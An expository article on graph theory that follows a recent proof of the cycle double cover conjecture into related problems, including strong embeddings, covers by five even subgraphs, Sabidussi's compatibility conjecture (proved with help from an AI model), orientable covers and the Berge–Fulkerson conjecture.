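A *minor* of a matroid is a smaller matroid obtained by deleting and contracting elements, as in a graph. Ury Jamshy and Michael Tarsi proved in 1989 that the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture is equivalent to the statement that every binary matroid without coloops and without F₇\* as a minor has a cycle double cover. We now know that this statement is true.

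The bound of eight does not carry over. For example, the theorem applies to the matroid whose zero-sum sets are the *cuts* of a complete graph on n vertices, where a cut consists of all edges between one group of vertices and the rest. The n cuts that each separate one vertex from the others together contain every edge twice. Oum cites a result of Nathan Linial, Roy Meshulam and Tarsi that fewer than n cuts cannot do this when n is at least 5.

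### Strong embeddings

A *strong embedding* of a graph is a drawing on a surface, without crossings, in which every face is a disc bounded by a cycle. The strong embedding conjecture is that every *2-connected* graph, meaning one that stays connected after we remove any single vertex, has a strong embedding. The face boundaries of a strong embedding form a cycle double cover.

The new theorem also proves this conjecture for cubic graphs. Any two edges at a vertex lie together in exactly one cycle of the cover, so the three discs at the vertex fit together around it. At a vertex of higher degree, the discs may form separate groups that touch only at the vertex. Carmesin calls the result a *pseudosurface* and gives the example of the bowtie, whose only cover produces two spheres that touch at the middle vertex.

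The bowtie is not 2-connected, but the same problem occurs in graphs that are. Suppose four parallel edges e₁, e₂, e₃ and e₄ join two vertices. The cycles e₁e₂ and e₃e₄, each taken twice, form a cover that gives two spheres touching at both vertices. The cycles e₁e₂, e₂e₃, e₃e₄ and e₄e₁ form another cover, which gives a single sphere.

A strong embedding therefore requires a cover that pairs the edges correctly at every vertex. The ring construction does not ensure this, because splitting a closed trail at a vertex can separate the discs there. In a version dated August 2026, Oum describes the strong embedding conjecture as open for general graphs.

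### Whether five even subgraphs are enough

Uldis Celmins and Myriam Preissmann independently conjectured in the 1980s that five even subgraphs are enough to cover every edge of any bridgeless graph twice. As we saw, four are not enough for a snark.

Hušek and Šámal found an exact condition for a three-bit flow to produce a cover by five even subgraphs labelled 000, 001, 010, 011 and 100. Let f be a nowhere-zero three-bit flow on a cubic graph, and define three sets.

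- F contains the edges whose vectors begin with 1.
- M contains the edges whose vector is 100.
- Z contains the vertices at the ends of the edges in M.

The compatibility equations for f have a solution that uses only these five labels if and only if every component of the graph without the edges in F contains an even number of vertices from Z.

The published proof uses annihilator flows, but we can also check the condition directly. Suppose such a solution exists. Only one of the five labels begins with 1, so F consists of the edges with the label 100, and M consists of the edges with both 100 and 000. Let P be the set of edges that have the label 000 but are not in M, all of which lie outside F. Each vertex in Z meets exactly one edge in M, because edges that meet have different vectors. Since the edges with the label 000 form an even subgraph, each vertex in Z meets an odd number of edges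 in P, and every other vertex meets an even number. By the handshaking lemma, each component contains an even number of vertices from Z.

Conversely, if the condition holds, we can pair the vertices of Z within each component, join each pair by a path, and add the paths modulo 2. This gives a set P with the same parities. We then choose the labels as follows.

| Edge e | Pair label |
|---|---|
| in F | {100, 100 + f(e)} |
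| in P | {000, f(e)} |
| in neither | the other two labels that begin with 0 |

At a vertex with no edges in F, the three vectors are 001, 010 and 011, and P contains none or two of the edges. In both cases, each label appears twice or not at all. At any other vertex, two edges lie in F. If their vectors are x and y, the third edge must have the labels 100 + x and 100 + y. These labels sum to x + y, as required. One of them is 000 exactly when the vertex is in Z, which is also when the third edge is in P.

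The conjecture about five subgraphs is therefore equivalent to the statement that every bridgeless cubic graph has a nowhere-zero three-bit flow that satisfies this condition. OpenAI's argument works for any nowhere-zero three-bit flow, but to prove the conjecture about five subgraphs we would have to find a suitable one.

For example, our flow on the Petersen graph fails the condition, because deleting the edges whose vectors begin with 1 leaves u₄v₄ as a separate component, and only u₄ is in Z. But the condition holds after we apply the linear map that sends 001, 010 and 100 to 100, 001 and 110, respectively. M then consists of u₀u₁, u₂v₂ and u₄v₄, and F is the cycle of length nine from the second cover. Deleting F leaves the edges u₁u₂, u₄u₀ and v₂v₄, whose ends are all in Z, and a star of three edges at v₃ with no vertex in Z.

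The conjecture was still open in the autumn of 2026, according to Zerafa (2026), in *A tris of perfect matchings in bridgeless claw-free cubic graphs*. Anush Hakobyan and Vahan Mkrtchyan proved in 2019 that it holds exactly when every bridgeless claw-free cubic graph has four perfect matchings that together contain all its edges. A *perfect matching* is a set of edges that meets every vertex exactly once, and a graph is *claw-free* if no vertex has three mutually non-adjacent neighbours. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Covering Bridgeless Claw-Free Cubic Graphs with Perfect Matchings*, proved that five perfect matchings are enough for these graphs, and that four can always cover at least 299/315 of the edges, or about 95%.

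Zerafa proved that every bridgeless claw-free cubic graph has three perfect matchings with no edge common to all three. In the main case, the graph comes from replacing every vertex of a bridgeless cubic graph with a triangle. A three-bit flow on the original graph gives even subgraphs F₁, F₂ and F₃ that together contain all its edges. For each Fᵢ, either one or three of the original edges outside Fᵢ meet each triangle. Those edges form a perfect matching once we add, in each triangle that meets only one of them, the edge between the other two corners. No original edge lies in all three matchings, because every original edge is in at least one Fᵢ. A triangle edge cannot lie in all three either, because the original edge at the opposite corner would then also lie in all three.

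### Sabidussi's compatibility conjecture

*Graph Puzzles III.1* (Ulyanov, July 2026) proved a related conjecture of Gert Sabidussi and used it to find five even subgraphs for many more graphs. An *Euler tour* is a closed walk that uses every edge of a graph exactly once. Sabidussi's conjecture is that, for any Euler tour of a connected graph whose degrees are all even and at least four, we can split the edges into cycles so that no cycle contains two edges that are consecutive in the tour.

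Ulyanov proves that we can colour the edges with the four two-bit vectors so that consecutive edges of the tour have different colours and each colour forms an even subgraph. We first choose the differences between consecutive colours. At each vertex v, a nonzero two-bit vector t_v determines these differences. If the tour passes through v an even number of times, they all equal t_v. Otherwise the last three are the three nonzero vectors, in an order that depends on t_v, and any earlier ones equal t_v. In both cases the differences at v are nonzero and sum to 00. Adding the differences along the tour gives the colours.

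The colours at each vertex now sum to 00, but each colour may still appear an odd number of times, since 00 + 01 + 10 + 11 = 00. Requiring the colour 11 to appear an even number of times at each vertex rules this out and gives one quadratic equation per vertex in the bits of the vectors t_v.

The proof solves these equations with the *Chevalley–Warning theorem*. It states that a system of polynomial equations modulo 2 has an even number of solutions if the degrees add up to less than the number of unknown bits. With N vertices, there are 2N unknown bits and N quadratic equations, so the degrees add up to 2N, which is slightly too much. But the left sides always sum to zero, so we can drop one equation and reduce the total to 2N − 2.

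The number of solutions is therefore even, but some may have the forbidden value t_v = 00. If we set t_v = 00 at some of the vertices, the number of solutions is still even by the same argument, as long as at least one vertex remains free. If we set t_v = 00 at every vertex, there is exactly one solution. With two vertices u and v, for instance, we start with an even number of solutions, subtract the four with t_u = 00 and the four with t_v = 00, and add back the one we subtracted twice, which leaves an odd number. By inclusion-exclusion, the number of allowed solutions is odd for any N, so at least one exists.

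Ulyanov describes the proof as "essentially due to" GPT-5.6 Pro, which produced it in two iterations of a prompt similar to OpenAI's, with a couple of extra hints. A Lean version is also available. Unlike OpenAI's proof, this one leads to quadratic equations, so we cannot solve them by Gaussian elimination.

The result about five subgraphs applies to cubic graphs with a *dominating* cycle, which is a cycle C that contains at least one end of every edge. Deleting the edges of C leaves separate edges and stars with three edges. Shrinking each of these pieces to a vertex gives a graph with degrees four and six, in which C is an Euler tour. We colour the edges of C as in the theorem. Each colour appears at none or two of the vertices where a piece meets C, and if it appears at two, we connect them through the piece. This gives one even subgraph for each of the four colours, and C is the fifth.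 Every edge of C lies in C and in one of the other four subgraphs. Every other edge has an end on C where two colours meet, so it lies in exactly two of the four.

The second cover of the Petersen graph has this form. Its cycle of length nine is dominating because it misses only v₃. In order from u₀u₁ through v₁, the other labels on the cycle's edges are 0, 2, 7, 0, 5, 2, 0, 7 and 5, and no two consecutive labels are equal.

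Some bridgeless cubic graphs have no dominating cycle. Replacing each vertex of the Petersen graph with a triangle gives one example. A dominating cycle would have to pass through all ten triangles, so shrinking each triangle back to a vertex would give a cycle through all ten vertices of the Petersen graph. We could then colour the edges of this cycle alternately red and blue and all other edges green, but the Petersen graph has no 3-edge-colouring.

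### Covers with directions

In an *orientable* cycle double cover, every cycle has a direction, and the two cycles on each edge run in opposite directions. OpenAI's proof works modulo 2, where every vector is its own negative, so it does not establish whether such directions exist.

The twists show what an extension to cubic graphs would require. The surface is orientable exactly when we can turn over some of the vertex discs so that every strip becomes flat. Turning over the disc at v changes the bits on its three edges. The condition is therefore that there are bits s_v with

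ε_e = 1 + s_u + s_v

for every edge e with ends u and v. If we substitute this into the compatibility equations, they remain linear. But the n bits s_v replace the 3n/2 edge bits, so the system now has 9n/2 equations in only 4n unknowns. The parity argument does not show that it has a solution.

We saw that cubic graphs with a 3-edge-colouring have orientable covers. Tutte proved the same for every graph with a nowhere-zero 4-flow. Zhang also recounts Tutte's result that a cubic graph has an orientable cover by three even subgraphs exactly when it is *bipartite*, meaning that its vertices can be split into two groups so that every edge joins a vertex in one group to a vertex in the other.

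Dan Archdeacon and François Jaeger conjectured that every bridgeless graph has an orientable cover by five even subgraphs. This would imply Tutte's conjecture that every bridgeless graph has a nowhere-zero flow modulo 5. We could number the subgraphs from 0 to 4, send each number as a flow around its subgraph, and add the flows. Each edge would then carry the difference of two different numbers, which is not 0 modulo 5. Recent progress on flows concerns graphs with much higher connectivity. For example, *Jaeger conjecture and Jaeger-Zhang conjecture* (Naserasr, 2026) gives a new proof of a theorem of Jafari that includes a bound for graphs that stay connected after we remove any five edges. No cubic graph has this property, because removing the three edges at a vertex isolates it.

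The new theorem does answer a weaker question about directions. The question, posed on Open Problem Garden before the proof, is whether every bridgeless graph has a list of directed cycles that uses each edge exactly twice in each direction. Every such graph does, because we can take a cycle double cover and include each of its cycles once in each direction.

### The Berge–Fulkerson conjecture

The Berge–Fulkerson conjecture states that every bridgeless cubic graph has six perfect matchings that together contain every edge exactly twice. According to Magalhães Júnior and Silva's *On some perfect matching conjectures in infinite, cubic, bridgeless graphs* (2026), it has been open since 1971. If the graph has a 3-edge-colouring, taking each colour class twice gives the six matchings.

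This conjecture also assigns two labels to every edge, one for each perfect matching that contains it. But each of the six labels must appear exactly once at every vertex, so the three pairs there share no labels. In OpenAI's construction, any two pairs at a vertex share a label. If we chose six of the eight three-bit vectors as labels, the sums of the pairs would not even form a flow, because at each vertex they would add up to the sum of the two unused vectors, which is not 000.

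If we replace each perfect matching with the edges outside it, the conjecture becomes that there are six even subgraphs that together contain every edge exactly four times. Taking the new double cover twice also covers every edge four times, but with up to sixteen even subgraphs. The 1983 theorem of Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger already gives such a cover with only seven.
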